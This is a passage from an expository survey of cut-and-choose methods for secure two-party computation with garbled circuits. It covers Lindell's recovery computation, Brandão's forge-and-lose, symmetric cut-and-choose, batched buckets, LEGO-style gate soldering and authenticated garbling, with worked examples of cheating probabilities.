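A more efficient method uses the existing wire labels. The checker learns only one of the two labels on an output wire, so returning that label proves what the output was. This is hard to do safely with many copies. If the checker returns the labels from every evaluation copy, the constructor can include one copy that outputs the checker's input, and that copy stays unopened half the time. If the checker returns a label from only one copy, the choice of copy can itself leak information about the checker's input. If all the copies share the same output labels, the checker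 learns both labels for each output wire from the check copies and can forge the result.

Mohassel and Riva make shared labels safe by delaying the opening of the check copies. The checker announces which copies it wants opened, then evaluates the others, takes the majority output, and commits to it along with its label. The constructor opens the check copies only after receiving this commitment. If they are correct, the checker opens its commitment. The checker can't change the result after seeing both labels, and the constructor learns the result only after passing the inspection.

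The protocol must prevent the checker from copying a commitment. Some garbling schemes include commitments to the output labels. A dishonest checker could send one of these back as its own without knowing what is inside, then open it later using what it learned from the check copies. Mohassel and Riva prevent this by using either a hash function that they treat as perfectly random or special commitments with proofs that the sender knows the contents.

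shelat and Shen keep different labels in each copy and have the checker prove that it knows one of them without saying which. The constructor encrypts a random number under the relevant output label from every evaluation copy. The checker decrypts one of the ciphertexts and returns the number. They describe two attacks on simple versions of this proof and repair both:

- The constructor encrypts a different number under each label, so that the answer identifies the copy. To prevent this, the checker first only commits to its answer. The constructor then reveals all the labels, and the checker opens its commitment only if every ciphertext contains the same number.
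- The constructor guesses which copy the checker will use and invents labels for all the others. If the guess is right, the checker's correct answer confirms it. To prevent this, the constructor commits to its output labels in advance, and the inspection of the check copies covers those commitments.

### Tying the run to the opened copies

In each of these attacks, the constructor changes something that opening a circuit doesn't test. The protocol has to tie everything in the run that opening doesn't check to the opened copies before the draw, so that a false value either shows up in the inspection or doesn't match those copies.

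In shelat and Shen's full protocol, the constructor derives most of its commitments for a copy from the same random seed as the circuit, so the checker can rebuild them when the copy is opened. The constructor also commits to the labels for its actual input in every copy, including the copies it will have to open. These commitments must use separate randomness, because otherwise opening a check copy would reveal the constructor's input.

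Opening also can't reveal a fault in the circuit that the parties agreed on, because the checker compares each copy with that circuit. Several prominent garbling schemes proved vulnerable to such a fault. They hide each output label by XORing it with two strings, one derived from each input label. If both inputs of a gate come from the same wire, the two strings can be identical and cancel out, which exposes output labels. The checker may then hold both labels for a wire even though the constructor garbled the circuit exactly as agreed. One safeguard is to remove such gates before garbling, which is always possible because a gate with the same bit on both inputs only copies that bit, inverts it or outputs a constant.

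## Requiring only one correct copy

A checker that gets conflicting outputs has evidence that the constructor cheated. Under the majority rule it must ignore that evidence, because any visible reaction could reveal its input. In 2013, three research teams independently found ways to use the evidence without revealing the checker's input, which cut the number of copies by about two thirds.

Two of the three approaches give the checker the constructor's input, x, whenever outputs conflict. The checker already knows its own input, y, and the agreed function, so it can then compute f(x, y) without a vote. One correct evaluation copy is therefore enough. If all the evaluation copies agree, their output is correct, and if they don't, the checker recovers x. This doesn't expose an honest constructor's input, because correct copies never conflict.

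### Recovering the constructor's input

Lindell's protocol builds on the one he published with Pinkas in 2011. It adds a small second secure computation, the recovery computation, which gives x to a checker that can prove the constructor cheated. The protocol runs in this order:

1. The constructor garbles n copies. Each output wire has the same two labels in every copy, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. The checker tosses a fair coin for each copy to decide whether to open or evaluate it. It gets its input labels through cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, which hides the draw from the constructor.
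3. The constructor sends the garbled circuits, a hash of every output label, and the values that fix the labels for its own input.
4. The checker announces the draw. The constructor sends its input labels for the evaluation copies, and the checker evaluates them.
5. The parties run the recovery computation. The constructor enters x again. The checker enters both labels of an output wire if it has them, and random values if it doesn't. If the two labels are correct, the checker receives x. Otherwise it receives nothing. The constructor receives nothing in either case.
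6. The constructor opens the check copies, and the checker inspects them.
7. The constructor proves in zero knowledge that it entered the same x in every evaluation copy and in the recovery computation.
8. The checker outputs the value that the evaluation copies agreed on, or f(x, y) if it had to recover x.

The hashes let the checker recognise whether a label stands for 0 or 1, but they don't reveal a label it doesn't have. If the constructor is honest, every evaluation copy gives the same label on a given output wire, and the checker never sees the other label before step 6. A checker that holds both labels for a wire in step 5 must therefore have evaluated two copies that gave different values for that wire.

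In the merger example, the constructor entered 0 and garbled one odd copy that outputs 1 if the rival's answer is no. Suppose that copy stays closed. If the rival answered no, it gets W0 from the good copies and W1 from the odd one. The rival enters both labels in the recovery computation, learns that the constructor's bit is 0, and outputs 0. If the rival answered yes, every copy gives W0, so the rival enters random values and also outputs 0.

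The constructor can't tell these two cases apart. The recovery computation happens in every run, is secure against malicious parties, and gives the constructor no output. The checker computes f(x, y) privately and sends the same kinds of messages in both cases.

If none of the evaluation copies gives a valid label for some output wire, the checker has no result. Whether this happens may depend on the checker's input, so the checker also has to hide this failure. It enters random values in the recovery computation and aborts only in step 6, when a bad check copy would also make it abort. The failure occurs only if all the evaluation copies are bad, so unless the constructor guessed the whole draw correctly, at least one check copy is bad too and the checker would have aborted anyway.

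The proof in step 7 also prevents the constructor from entering x in the copies and a different value, x′, in the recovery computation. If the constructor could do this, the checker would output f(x, y) when the copies agreed and f(x′, y) when they conflicted, so anyone who later saw the result might work out which had happened. Lindell derives the constructor's labels in both computations from the same published values, so a single proof per input wire covers them all.

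Tossing a coin for each copy also required a change to the oblivious transfer. In the 2011 protocol, the checker proved its choice by returning both labels for each copy it opened. That proof works only if the number of opened copies is fixed, because otherwise a dishonest checker could hold both labels in a copy that it claims to be evaluating. Lindell has the constructor add a random "check value" for each copy, which the checker receives only if it takes a single label per wire in that copy. The checker returns these values when it announces which copies were chosen for opening.

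### Why the check copies stay closed until the end

An opened copy reveals both labels of every output wire. Since all the copies share these labels, a checker that saw an opened copy before the recovery computation could enter the two labels as proof of cheating and learn an honest constructor's input. The constructor therefore opens the check copies only after the recovery computation. Mohassel and Riva delay the opening for a similar reason, to stop the checker from forging the constructor's result.

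The parties could avoid the delay by using different output labels in each copy, but the recovery computation would then have to recognise a conflict between any two copies, which would make its circuit much larger. The delay doesn't help a dishonest constructor, because it has fixed every circuit and input label by the end of step 3 and can't repair a bad check copy after learning the draw in step 4.

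The constructor could still try to make the recovery computation reject a valid proof. The circuit for that computation is supposed to contain the correct output labels, but the constructor could put in different ones. To prevent this, the checker hashes the labels in the opened copies of the recovery circuit and compares the results with the hashes from step 3. This works only if the constructor cannot find two labels with the same hash. Otherwise it could use one in the main circuits and the other in the recovery circuit, and the checker's valid proof would fail.

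### The 2^-n bound

To cheat successfully, the constructor must now spoil every evaluation copy and no check copy. One good evaluation copy gives the checker the right answer, either directly or through a conflict, and one bad check copy makes the checker abort. Whichever copies the constructor spoils, all n coin flips must match its choice, so its chance of success is 2^-n.

Forty copies are therefore enough to reduce a cheating constructor's chance of success to 2^-40, while the majority rule needs 125 to 128. With 40 copies and half of them opened, the constructor's chance of success under the majority rule would be about 1 in 4,600.

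If the checker always opened exactly half of the copies, the constructor would know how many to spoil and would only have to guess which. There are C(n, n/2) possibilities, fewer than 2^n:

| Copies | Exactly half opened | A coin toss for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/70 | 1/256 |
| 10 | 1/252 | 1/1,024 |
| 40 | 2^-37.0 | 2^-40 |
| 44 | 2^-40.9 | 2^-44 |

Reaching 2^-40 with half opened takes 44 copies, which Lindell considers reason enough to toss coins instead.

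No other way of drawing the copies can do better than fair coins. Under any rule, the probabilities of opening each of the 2^n subsets add up to 1, so at least one subset has a probability of 2^-n or more. A constructor that knows the rule can garble the copies in the most likely subset correctly and put the same flaw in all the others. If that subset is opened, the inspection passes and every evaluation copy gives the same wrong answer. The checker then has no correct output to compare it with, so no method of combining the outputs can help. Fair coins make all subsets equally likely, so the constructor gains nothing by preferring one.

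The checker can't open all n copies, because it would have none left to evaluate. Lindell's protocol therefore excludes that subset, which leaves 2^n − 1 subsets and raises the constructor's chance of cheating successfully to 1/(2^n − 1). The increase is about one part in a trillion with 40 copies, but with only one copy the constructor always succeeds, because the checker has to evaluate that copy.

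All these copies protect only the checker. An honest constructor is as safe with one copy as with 40, because its protection comes from the encryption and the oblivious transfer.

Lindell's protocol also needs far fewer copies when the aim is only to deter cheating. It catches a cheater with 99% probability using 8 copies, compared with 24 for the 2011 protocol. In this setting the checker must be able to announce that it caught the constructor, but it can do so safely only if it found a bad check copy. It must still keep quiet about conflicting outputs. The constructor can spoil a single copy and avoid public exposure half the time, although the checker still gets the right answer in nearly all of those runs. Lindell's proof accounts for this with a slightly weaker bound of 2^(-n+1), or 1/128 for 8 copies.

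### What the recovery computation costs

The recovery computation must also withstand a cheating constructor. Lindell runs it with the 2011 protocol, so it relies on majority cut-and-choose and needs about 3n copies of its own circuit. The method therefore saves work only if that circuit is much smaller than the main one.

A straightforward recovery circuit is large because it compares the checker's two labels with the correct pair for every output wire. For 128 output wires and 80-bit labels, it needs more than 20,000 gates, about three times as many as the 6,800-gate AES circuit that Lindell uses for comparison. These counts exclude XOR gates, which take almost no work to garble.

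Lindell shrinks the circuit in two steps. First, the constructor chooses the output labels so that the two labels of every wire have the same XOR, a secret string Δ. A checker who has both labels of any wire can compute Δ, but having only one label per wire reveals nothing about it. The checker then has to enter only Δ, and 40 bits of it are enough because a guess succeeds with probability 2^-40.

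The second step moves the comparison into the oblivious transfers. The constructor splits a random key into 40 shares, strings whose XOR is the key. For each bit of Δ, it offers two strings, with the real share in the position that matches the bit and a random string in the other. A checker that knows Δ picks all 40 real shares and combines them into the key. A single wrong bit leaves the key completely hidden. The circuit then needs only one AND gate for each bit of x, and the key makes these gates output x.

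For a 128-bit input, the recovery circuit has 128 gates, so 128 copies of it contain 16,384 garbled gates. Forty copies of the AES circuit contain another 272,000, while the 125 copies needed under the majority rule would contain 850,000. If the main circuit has |C| gates and the constructor's input has ℓ bits, Lindell's method requires n|C| + 3nℓ garbled gates, compared with about 3n|C| under the majority rule. Lindell's method therefore requires fewer when |C| is greater than 1.5ℓ, which is 192 gates for a 128-bit input.

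The merger function falls below this threshold. It has one gate and a one-bit input from the constructor, so with n = 40 the majority rule needs 120 garbled gates and Lindell's method needs 160. The recovery circuit's size depends on the constructor's input, not on the function, so it matters less as the main circuit grows.

Counting gates leaves out the slower public-key operations. For AES, Lindell's method needs about 3.7 million symmetric encryptions instead of 11 million, but 309,120 fixed-base exponentiations (which computers can speed up with stored tables) instead of 224,000. By his formulas, about 248,000 of these exponentiations are for the recovery computation, largely because the count assumes the checker enters two full 80-bit labels. If the checker entered 40 bits of Δ instead, the same formulas would give a total of about 158,000.

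### Recovering the input without further messages

*Secure Two-Party Computation with Reusable Bit-Commitments* (Brandão, 2013) removes the recovery computation with a technique called "forge-and-lose". The checker already has an encryption of the constructor's input x. If the constructor forges an output, the checker can combine it with a correct output to get the key and decrypt x.

The key is the pair of primes, known only to the constructor, whose product is a large number N. In modular arithmetic, a square can have several square roots. Brandão's scheme uses two roots of each square, one for 0 and one for 1. Anyone can produce a square with one known root by choosing the root and squaring it, but finding both roots of the same square is as hard as factoring N.

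To see why with small numbers, let N be 77, or 7 × 11. Both 68 and 75 leave the remainder 4 when squared and divided by 77, so they are two roots of the same square. In the scheme, 68 stands for 0 and 75 for 1. Their difference is 7, which is a factor of 77. With numbers of realistic size, the greatest common divisor of N and the difference is also a factor of N, and computers can find it quickly. Brandão's estimates use an N of 3,072 bits.

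At the start, the constructor encrypts x so that anyone who can factor N can decrypt it, and proves in zero knowledge that x is the input it will use. It also publishes a square for each output wire. When the checker evaluates a copy, each output label gives it one of two roots of that wire's square, one root for 0 and the other for 1. If a forged copy and a correct one give different output bits on a wire, the checker gets both roots, factors N, decrypts x and computes the result.

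An opened copy must not reveal both roots, since the checker could then decrypt an honest constructor's input. Brandão therefore makes each copy's two output labels roots of new squares used only in that copy, and the checker has to multiply a label by a further number to get a root of the published square. The constructor reveals the labels but not these multipliers for a check copy, while for an evaluation copy it reveals the multipliers and the checker gets one label by evaluating the circuit. The constructor commits to all of these values before the draw, so if a copy's labels and multipliers don't fit together, at least one of the two uses, checking or evaluation, would expose the fault.

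Unlike in Lindell's protocol, the checker can therefore inspect the check copies before it evaluates the others. After the inspection, it needs no further message from the constructor to get the result. But Brandão warns that, when the protocol is part of a larger one, the constructor must not be able to tell whether the checker got the result by the normal route or by decrypting x. A noticeable delay before the checker's next message could reveal which.

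To limit a cheater's chance of success to 2^-40, Brandão uses 41 copies and evaluates at most 20 of them. Exactly half of the 2^41 possible draws meet that limit, which leaves 2^40. The commitments and proofs replace the recovery computation as the main overhead. Brandão estimates that they add 55% to the data for the garbled circuits for AES and 8% for the SHA-256 hash function, whose circuit is about 13 times as large. Security relies on a different assumption from Lindell's, that nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are squares modulo N without knowing the factors of N.

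If the checker can recover x without further messages, the protocol can be cut to one message in each direction. *Non-Interactive Secure Computation Based on Cut-and-Choose* (Afshar, Mohassel and colleagues, 2014) does this and still needs only n circuits for a cheating probability of 2^-n. Mohassel and Rosulek describe it as optimal in the number of rounds.

With only two messages, the checker must send the first, and the constructor's reply must contain everything else. The checker therefore has to choose which copies to open before the constructor has sent any, and its message must hide that choice. The reply must let the checker open the chosen copies, evaluate the others and resolve any conflict by itself.

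The two parties don't have to be online at the same time. Afshar and colleagues also consider a version in which the checker publishes its message once and many constructors reply to it, much as many people can encrypt messages under one public key. Reusing the message requires some care because its choice of copies stays the same. A constructor that spoils one copy and finds out whether the checker rejected its reply learns whether that copy was among those chosen. Afshar and colleagues reported that their prototype evaluated the AES circuit in about 6.4 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

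### Circuits from both parties

The third approach of 2013 needs only one correct evaluation copy but never reveals a cheater's input. In *Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose*, Huang, Katz and Evans have both parties garble n circuits. Each party opens half of the other's circuits and evaluates the rest. The protocol extends an earlier one by Mohassel and Franklin, in which each party garbled a single circuit and a cheater could learn one bit it shouldn't.

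A party accepts an output bit only if each party obtained that bit from at least one of the other's circuits. An honest party's circuits are all correct, so a cheater can get only the true output from them, and the honest party will never accept a wrong bit. The honest party will find the true bit as long as at least one of the cheater's unopened circuits is correct.

The parties have to compare what they obtained without revealing more than the result. For each output wire, each party draws two secrets, one for 0 and one for 1. It splits each secret into n shares, so that it takes n/2 + 1 of them to reconstruct the secret, and uses one share as the output label in each circuit. Opening half of the circuits gives the other party n/2 shares of both secrets, one too few. Evaluating a correct circuit adds one share of the secret for the true output bit, so the other party can reconstruct only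 that secret.

Each party can therefore reconstruct the other's secret for the correct output bit but learns nothing about the secret for the other bit. The parties then run a secure equality test, which tells them only whether their entries are the same. They first test 0, with each party entering its own secret for 0 together with the one it reconstructed. If the entries match, the output bit is 0. If not, they test 1 the same way. If that test also fails, they abort because somebody must have cheated.

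The sharing scheme is verifiable, so a party that opens a circuit can confirm that the circuit's labels are valid shares. Each party must also use the same input as constructor and as checker. Huang and colleagues enforce this by tying the labels that a party sends for its own input to the messages it used in the oblivious transfers.

Since n/2 shares must fall exactly one short of the threshold, the parties have to open a fixed number of circuits and can't toss a coin for each. A cheater therefore succeeds with probability 1/C(n, n/2), and reaching 2^-40 requires 44 circuits from each party, or 88 in total. The parties garble their sets at the same time, so the running time grows by a smaller factor than the total number of circuits. Both parties also receive the output without extra steps, whereas a one-sided protocol needs a safe way to return the constructor's result.

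Huang and colleagues tested a Java implementation with 84 circuits per party, enough to limit a cheater's chance of success to 2^-80. On two laptops, each using one processor core, it took 1.4 milliseconds per gate, while an earlier majority-rule implementation by Kreuter, shelat and Shen took about 8 milliseconds. Using fewer circuits would explain at most a threefold gain. Huang and colleagues suggest that differences in hardware or programming may account for the rest.

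## Sharing the checks across many runs or many gates

A single run, where the constructor only has to guess one draw, requires forty copies. Parties who compute the same function many times need fewer copies per run if they check the circuits for all their runs together. A cheating constructor must then get its bad circuits past the check and also have enough of them land in the same run, which it can't control. The same approach works within a single run if the parties check individual gates instead of whole circuits.

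### Two random draws

Two teams published the method for repeated runs independently in 2014: Lindell and Riva, in *Cut-and-Choose Yao-Based Secure Computation in the Online/Offline and Batch Settings*, and Huang, Katz and colleagues, in *Amortizing Garbled Circuits*. Both built on Lindell's 2013 protocol, so a run gives the right result if at least one of its evaluation copies is correct. For N runs, the parties proceed as follows:

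1. The constructor garbles T circuits and sends them.
2. The parties open a random part of them, and the checker stops if it finds a bad one.
3. The checker puts the remaining circuits at random into N groups of B circuits, called buckets.
4. Each run uses the circuits in one bucket as its evaluation copies.

The constructor learns the results of both draws only after it has fixed all T circuits. It wins only if every bad circuit stays closed and some bucket contains nothing but bad circuits. Making more bad circuits raises the chance of filling a bucket with them, but also the chance that one is opened.

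Suppose the parties plan three runs. The constructor garbles 12 circuits, the parties open six, and the other six go into three buckets of two.

| Bad circuits | All stay closed | Some bucket is then entirely bad | Constructor wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5/22 | 1/5 | 1/22 |
| 3 | 1/11 | 3/5 | 3/55 |
| 4 | 1/33 | 1 | 1/33 |

The constructor does best by making three bad circuits, and then wins about once in 18 attempts. This is hardly better than giving each run its own four copies, where Lindell's coin tosses let the constructor win any given run with probability 1/15. With 1,000 runs and still four circuits per run, the constructor's chance of winning at least one of the 1,000 runs falls to about 1 in 5,300, because two bad circuits rarely land in the same bucket when there are 1,000 buckets.

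In general, let p be the share of circuits that stay closed. All b bad circuits stay closed with probability at most p^b. If they do, any particular bucket is equally likely to hold any of the C(NB, B) possible sets of B closed circuits, and C(b, B) of those sets are entirely bad. Adding up over N buckets, the constructor wins with probability at most

N · p^b · C(b, B) / C(NB, B).

When the parties open half of the circuits, p^b is 2^-b. A set of b bad circuits has 2^b subsets in total, and C(b, B) counts only those of size B, so p^b · C(b, B) is at most 1 for any b. Since C(NB, B) is at least N^B, the constructor's chance is at most N^(1−B). To bring this down to 2^-s, it is enough that

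B ≥ s / log₂ N + 1.

Adding a circuit to every bucket therefore divides this bound by N, whereas adding a copy in a single run halves the constructor's chance of cheating successfully. Lindell and Riva prove a slightly better condition, B ≥ s / (1 + log₂ N) + 1. For 512 runs and s = 40, it gives buckets of five, or ten circuits per run including the opened ones.

Each bucket needs more than one circuit, because a bad circuit alone in its bucket would decide the result of that run if it wasn't opened for checking. Even buckets of two need about 550 billion runs under Lindell and Riva's condition.

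### How many circuits each run needs

When there are many runs, the parties can often build fewer circuits by opening less than half of them and making each bucket slightly larger. For 1,024 runs, opening half requires ten circuits per run, but Lindell and Riva's protocol requires 7.06 if the parties open 15% and use buckets of six. Huang and colleagues' protocol always opens half. The table gives results from both papers for a cheating probability of 2^-40.

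| Runs | Share opened | Bucket size | Circuits per run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16 | 32 | Huang and colleagues |
| 7 | 50% | 10 | 20 | Huang and colleagues |
| 32 | 25% | 10 | 13.3 | Lindell and Riva |
| 100 | 50% | 6 | 12 | Huang and colleagues |
| 1,024 | 15% | 6 | 7.06 | Lindell and Riva |
| 3,500 | 50% | 4 | 8 | Huang and colleagues |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 4 | 4.08 | Lindell and Riva |

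The saving is larger than a comparison with 40 copies suggests. A constructor can try to cheat in every run, so with 40 copies per run, its chance of succeeding at least once in a series is higher than 2^-40. According to Huang and colleagues, 3,500 successive runs of Lindell's protocol would need 51 copies each.

Lindell and Riva recommend calculating the exact probability for each set of parameters, because their general theorem can require larger buckets than necessary. For 1,024 runs with 30% of the circuits opened, the theorem requires buckets of six. The formula above shows that buckets of five are enough, with a cheating probability of at most 2^-40.85. With buckets of five, the constructor's best strategy is to spoil 16 of the 7,315 circuits.

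The parties may still want to open more circuits than necessary, because they can check circuits in an offline phase, before they know their inputs, but must evaluate them in the online phase. If they open 90% of the circuits for 1,024 runs, they need 40 circuits per run but evaluate only four of them online.

### Adapting the single-run protocol

Pooling circuits breaks the mechanism that gives the checker the constructor's input when outputs conflict. In Lindell's protocol, all copies share the same output labels, and having both labels for a wire proves that the constructor cheated. The correct outputs differ across runs, so the checker would soon hold both labels even if the constructor were honest.

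Lindell and Riva therefore give every circuit its own output labels and every bucket its own secret, D. For each output wire, the constructor picks a random string R, then encrypts R under each circuit's label for 0 and R ⊕ D under each circuit's label for 1. If two circuits in the bucket give different outputs, the checker decrypts both strings, XORs them to get D, and enters D in the recovery computation.

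Only one circuit in the bucket has to be good, so the other may produce a garbage string, in which case the checker can't obtain D. The constructor must later open its commitments to the output labels. The checker accepts the output of the circuit whose labels match.

The recovery computation still relies on a majority of correct circuits, but the parties can pool its circuits across runs too. For 1,024 runs, this reduces the number of small circuits needed per run from 125 to 20.

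The usual methods for keeping inputs consistent assume that the parties know their inputs before the inspection. To move this work offline, Lindell and Riva split the constructor's input x into two parts whose XOR is x. The constructor picks the first part at random and proves offline that this part is the same in every circuit of a bucket. Once the constructor knows x, it computes the second part and sends it openly. The second part reveals nothing about x because the first stays secret. Lindell and Riva handle the checker's input similarly.

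Sending circuits early also creates a problem, because standard proofs for garbled circuits assume that the checker chooses its input before it sees the circuit. Lindell and Riva offer two solutions. The constructor can commit to the evaluation circuits offline and send them only when the inputs are known, which slows the online phase. Alternatively, it can send them offline using a garbling method whose proof treats a hash function as perfectly random.

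### One circuit per run

In *Cross&Clean* (2016), Nielsen and Orlandi showed that the number of circuits per run doesn't have to grow with the security level, provided the circuit and the number of runs are both large enough. Their protocol allows a few runs to go wrong and repairs them afterwards.

Each party garbles circuits for the other. In one version, each garbles 1.25 circuits per run and the other party opens a fifth of them, which leaves one for each run. If b circuits are bad, the chance that none of them is opened is at most 0.8^b, so the chance that 125 or more bad circuits all go unopened is below 2^-40, however many runs there are.

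Each party then evaluates the other's circuits. A cheater gets correct results from the honest party's circuits, but the honest party may get a wrong result, or none, in a limited number of runs. To fill in missing results, each party can have that many runs recomputed with a slower protocol that is secure against malicious parties, without revealing which runs it chose.

To find any wrong results that remain, the parties run a final secure computation that looks for the first run where their results differ. It recomputes that run to find out who cheated, and gives the honest party a key that decrypts all the cheater's inputs. The honest party can then compute every result itself. The cheater doesn't learn whether the honest party received the key.

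Nielsen and Orlandi say their protocol needs 2.5 to 2.8 times as many encryptions per gate as Yao's protocol for semi-honest parties, depending on the garbling method. This figure excludes the repair steps, whose overhead per run doesn't depend on the size of the circuit as long as there are at least as many runs as gates. They describe the work as theoretical and did not try to make the protocol fast in practice.

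### Checking gates instead of circuits

Buckets predate these protocols for repeated runs. Nielsen and Orlandi's 2009 paper *LEGO for Two-Party Secure Computation* used them for the gates of a single circuit. The constructor garbles many separate gates, the checker tests a random subset, and the rest go into buckets. Each bucket then serves as one gate in the agreed circuit.

N is now the number of gates, so even a single run can benefit. The AES circuit has about 6,800 non-XOR gates. By Lindell and Riva's condition, buckets of four would be enough if the parties opened half of the gates and could always recognise a bad one. That makes eight garbled gates for every gate in the circuit, compared with 40 for a single run with whole circuits.

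The difficulty is connecting the gates. The constructor garbles them separately, so their labels are unrelated and one gate's output label can't serve as a key for the next. The parties therefore have to "solder" the gates together.

Suppose labels are only four bits long, and the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret string, Δ = 1011. The first gate's output labels are 0110 for 0 and 1101 for 1. The second gate's input labels are 1100 for 0 and 0111 for 1. To solder the wires, the constructor reveals 1010, the XOR of the two labels for 0. A checker that holds 1101 XORs it with 1010 and gets 0111, the second gate's label for 1. A checker that holds 0110 gets 1100, the label for 0. The checker doesn't learn which bit it has in either case.

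A cheating constructor could reveal 0001 instead, which would flip every bit on that wire. It must therefore commit to the labels before the draw, using homomorphic commitments. These let the checker combine the commitments to two labels into a commitment to their XOR, which the constructor can open without revealing either label.

LEGO used Pedersen commitments, which require slow public-key operations for every gate. It also used numbers modulo a prime as labels, which ruled out free XOR gates. *MiniLEGO* (Frederiksen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2013) replaced these commitments with ones based on oblivious transfer and XOR. Apart from an initial set of oblivious transfers, whose number doesn't depend on the size of the circuit, the protocol uses only fast symmetric operations. The parties handle XOR and NOT gates during soldering, by soldering a wire to the XOR of two others or by including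 Δ to flip a bit.

Within a bucket, the parties solder all the gates to the same input and output wires. The checker evaluates every gate and takes the output label that more than half of them produce.

### When a check can miss a bad gate

Opening a whole garbled circuit shows whether it is correct, but opening a gate in MiniLEGO does not, because all the gates share the secret Δ, so the constructor can't reveal both labels of any wire. With both labels of even one wire, the checker could compute Δ, turn any label into its opposite, and evaluate the circuit on inputs of its choice.

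The checker therefore picks one of the four possible input pairs at random and receives one label for each wire. It evaluates the gate and checks that the output is right for that pair. In the tampered AND gate from the merger example, only the row for inputs 0 and 1 was wrong, so three of the four tests would pass.

*The Cut-and-Choose Game and its Application to Cryptographic Protocols*, by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, defines the detection rate, τ, as the chance that checking a bad item exposes it, and gives τ = 1/4 for MiniLEGO. If the parties open i bad gates, all of them pass with probability (1 − τ)^i.

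To see what this does to the bound, suppose again that one good gate is enough to protect a bucket. The B bad gates that fill a bucket must all stay closed. Any other bad gate escapes notice if it stays closed or if the check misses it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)τ. For large N, the constructor's chance is therefore at most about

N · p^B · (1 − (1 − p)τ)^(b−B) · C(b, B) / C(NB, B).

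When half of the gates are opened, each additional bad gate escapes detection with probability 1/2 if τ = 1 and 7/8 if τ = 1/4. For the AES circuit with buckets of four, this drop in τ raises the constructor's best chance of cheating successfully from 2^-43.5 to 2^-35.9, and its best plan is to spoil about 31 gates instead of seven. Adding a fifth gate to each bucket makes up for the weaker detection, lowering the constructor's chance to about 2^-48.

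MiniLEGO needs larger buckets because a majority of the gates in every bucket must be good. A cheating constructor has to fill only just over half of a bucket with bad gates, and by a similar calculation the AES circuit would need buckets of nine.

Later protocols reduced both overheads. One garbling method uses two encrypted rows per gate instead of four, so checking a bad gate exposes it half of the time. If the checker can also recognise valid output labels by itself, one good gate per bucket is enough. Two valid labels that disagree differ by Δ, which lets the checker recover the constructor's input, much as in Lindell's protocol.

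The constructor can make every check conclusive by giving each gate its own Δ. It can then open a gate completely without compromising the others, but soldering has to account for the different values of Δ as well as the different labels.

### From single gates to larger components

Although LEGO needed fewer garbled gates, it took years to become practical. Huang and Zhu (2015), in *Revisiting LEGOs*, still saw a substantial gap between the idea and a working implementation, partly because of the overhead of soldering. Frederiksen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2015), in *TinyLEGO*, filled the buckets with a mix of AND gates and "wire authenticators", components that let the checker test whether a label is valid. Nielsen, Schneider and Trifiletti (2017), in *Constant Round Maliciously Secure 2PC with Function-independent Preprocessing using LEGO*, were the first to implement a protocol from the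 LEGO family.

*DUPLO*, by Kolesnikov, Nielsen and colleagues, lets the parties open and bucket components of any size between a single gate and a whole circuit. Larger components need less soldering because the wires inside them are already connected. But a circuit contains fewer of them, so N is smaller and the buckets have to be larger.

AES shows how the two effects compare. Its 6,800 gates belong to 200 identical components with 34 gates each, and each component has eight input wires and eight output wires. If checks are conclusive and the parties open half of the items, Lindell and Riva's condition gives:

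| Item checked | Items in the circuit | Bucket size | Garbled gates | Wires to solder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gate | 6,800 | 4 | 54,400 | 81,600 |
| 34-gate component | 200 | 6 | 81,600 | 19,200 |

Using components takes 50% more garbled gates but less than a quarter of the soldering. Since soldering was the bottleneck in these protocols, larger components can be faster overall. Bucketing also works for items that aren't part of any circuit, such as the random AND triples used by protocols that authenticate a single circuit.

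### What the parties must prepare in advance

To pool whole circuits, the parties must know the function before they start and use the same one in every run. Huang and colleagues expect this to be common in commercial use, because a service usually offers its customers a small number of fixed actions. The parties could instead prepare universal circuits, which take a description of the function as part of the input, but these are much larger than circuits built for one function.

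With single gates, the parties can start preparing before they know which function they will compute, as they do in Nielsen and colleagues' protocol. They only need to decide how many gates to make, and if the function turns out to need more, they must make another batch.

Preparing for many runs also takes up storage. At 256 bits per gate, a garbled AES circuit occupies about 218 kilobytes. With buckets of six, 1,024 runs leave the checker with 6,144 unopened circuits, or about 1.3 gigabytes. A million runs with buckets of four would take about 870 gigabytes. The constructor could instead send each bucket just before its run, but then the parties would have to wait for the circuits to cross the network.

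## Authenticating every value in a single circuit

In every protocol so far, the constructor builds more circuits, components or gates than the result needs. In a fourth approach, the parties build a single circuit and attach a tag to every value in it. The checker tests each value when it reaches that value and stops if a tag is wrong, so the parties don't have to open and discard any copies of the circuit. *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation* (Wang, Ranellucci and Katz, 2017) introduced this approach to avoid sending dozens of copies of a large circuit.

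The checker decrypts only one row of each gate, so it doesn't need to know whether the other three are correct. In the lecture notes *Authenticated Garbling*, Heath (2025) identifies two remaining problems. The checker must be able to tell when a row it decrypts is wrong, and the constructor must learn nothing from seeing the checker stop.

### Masks that neither party knows

In the merger example, the constructor shuffled the four encrypted rows of the AND gate so that the checker could learn nothing from a row's position. A common way to do this is to give each wire a random bit called a mask. The checker sees each wire's masked value, which is the true bit XORed with the mask, and uses a gate's two masked inputs to find the row to decrypt.

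In ordinary garbling the constructor chooses the masks, so an abort can reveal a gate's true inputs to it. Suppose the constructor damages only the row for masked inputs 0 and 0, and the checker stops when it finds the damage. The constructor then knows that both masked inputs were 0, so the true inputs were equal to the two masks it chose.

Wang and colleagues solve this by splitting each mask into two random shares, r and t, whose XOR is the mask. The constructor holds r and the checker holds t, so neither knows the masks of the inner wires. But the constructor can no longer fill in the gate's table alone, because the masked outputs depend on masks it doesn't know, so the parties also split the table's entries into shares.

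### A tag for every share

The constructor could still reverse a gate's output by flipping its share of an entry. To prevent this, the checker holds a secret key Δ for the whole run and a separate random key K for each of the constructor's bits. For a bit x, the constructor holds x and the tag

M = K ⊕ xΔ.

Suppose the keys are four bits long, with Δ = 0101 and K = 1100. The tag for 0 is 1100, and the tag for 1 is 1001. A constructor whose bit is 1 holds 1001 but knows neither K nor Δ. To pass the bit off as 0, it must turn 1001 into 1100, which requires XORing it with Δ. It has to guess Δ, and the guess is right with probability 1/16. If Δ has 40 bits, the probability is 2^-40. A wrong guess makes the checker stop, so the constructor can't try again.

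XORing the tags of two bits gives a valid tag for the XOR of the bits, under the XOR of the bits' keys. The parties can therefore handle XOR gates without sending anything.

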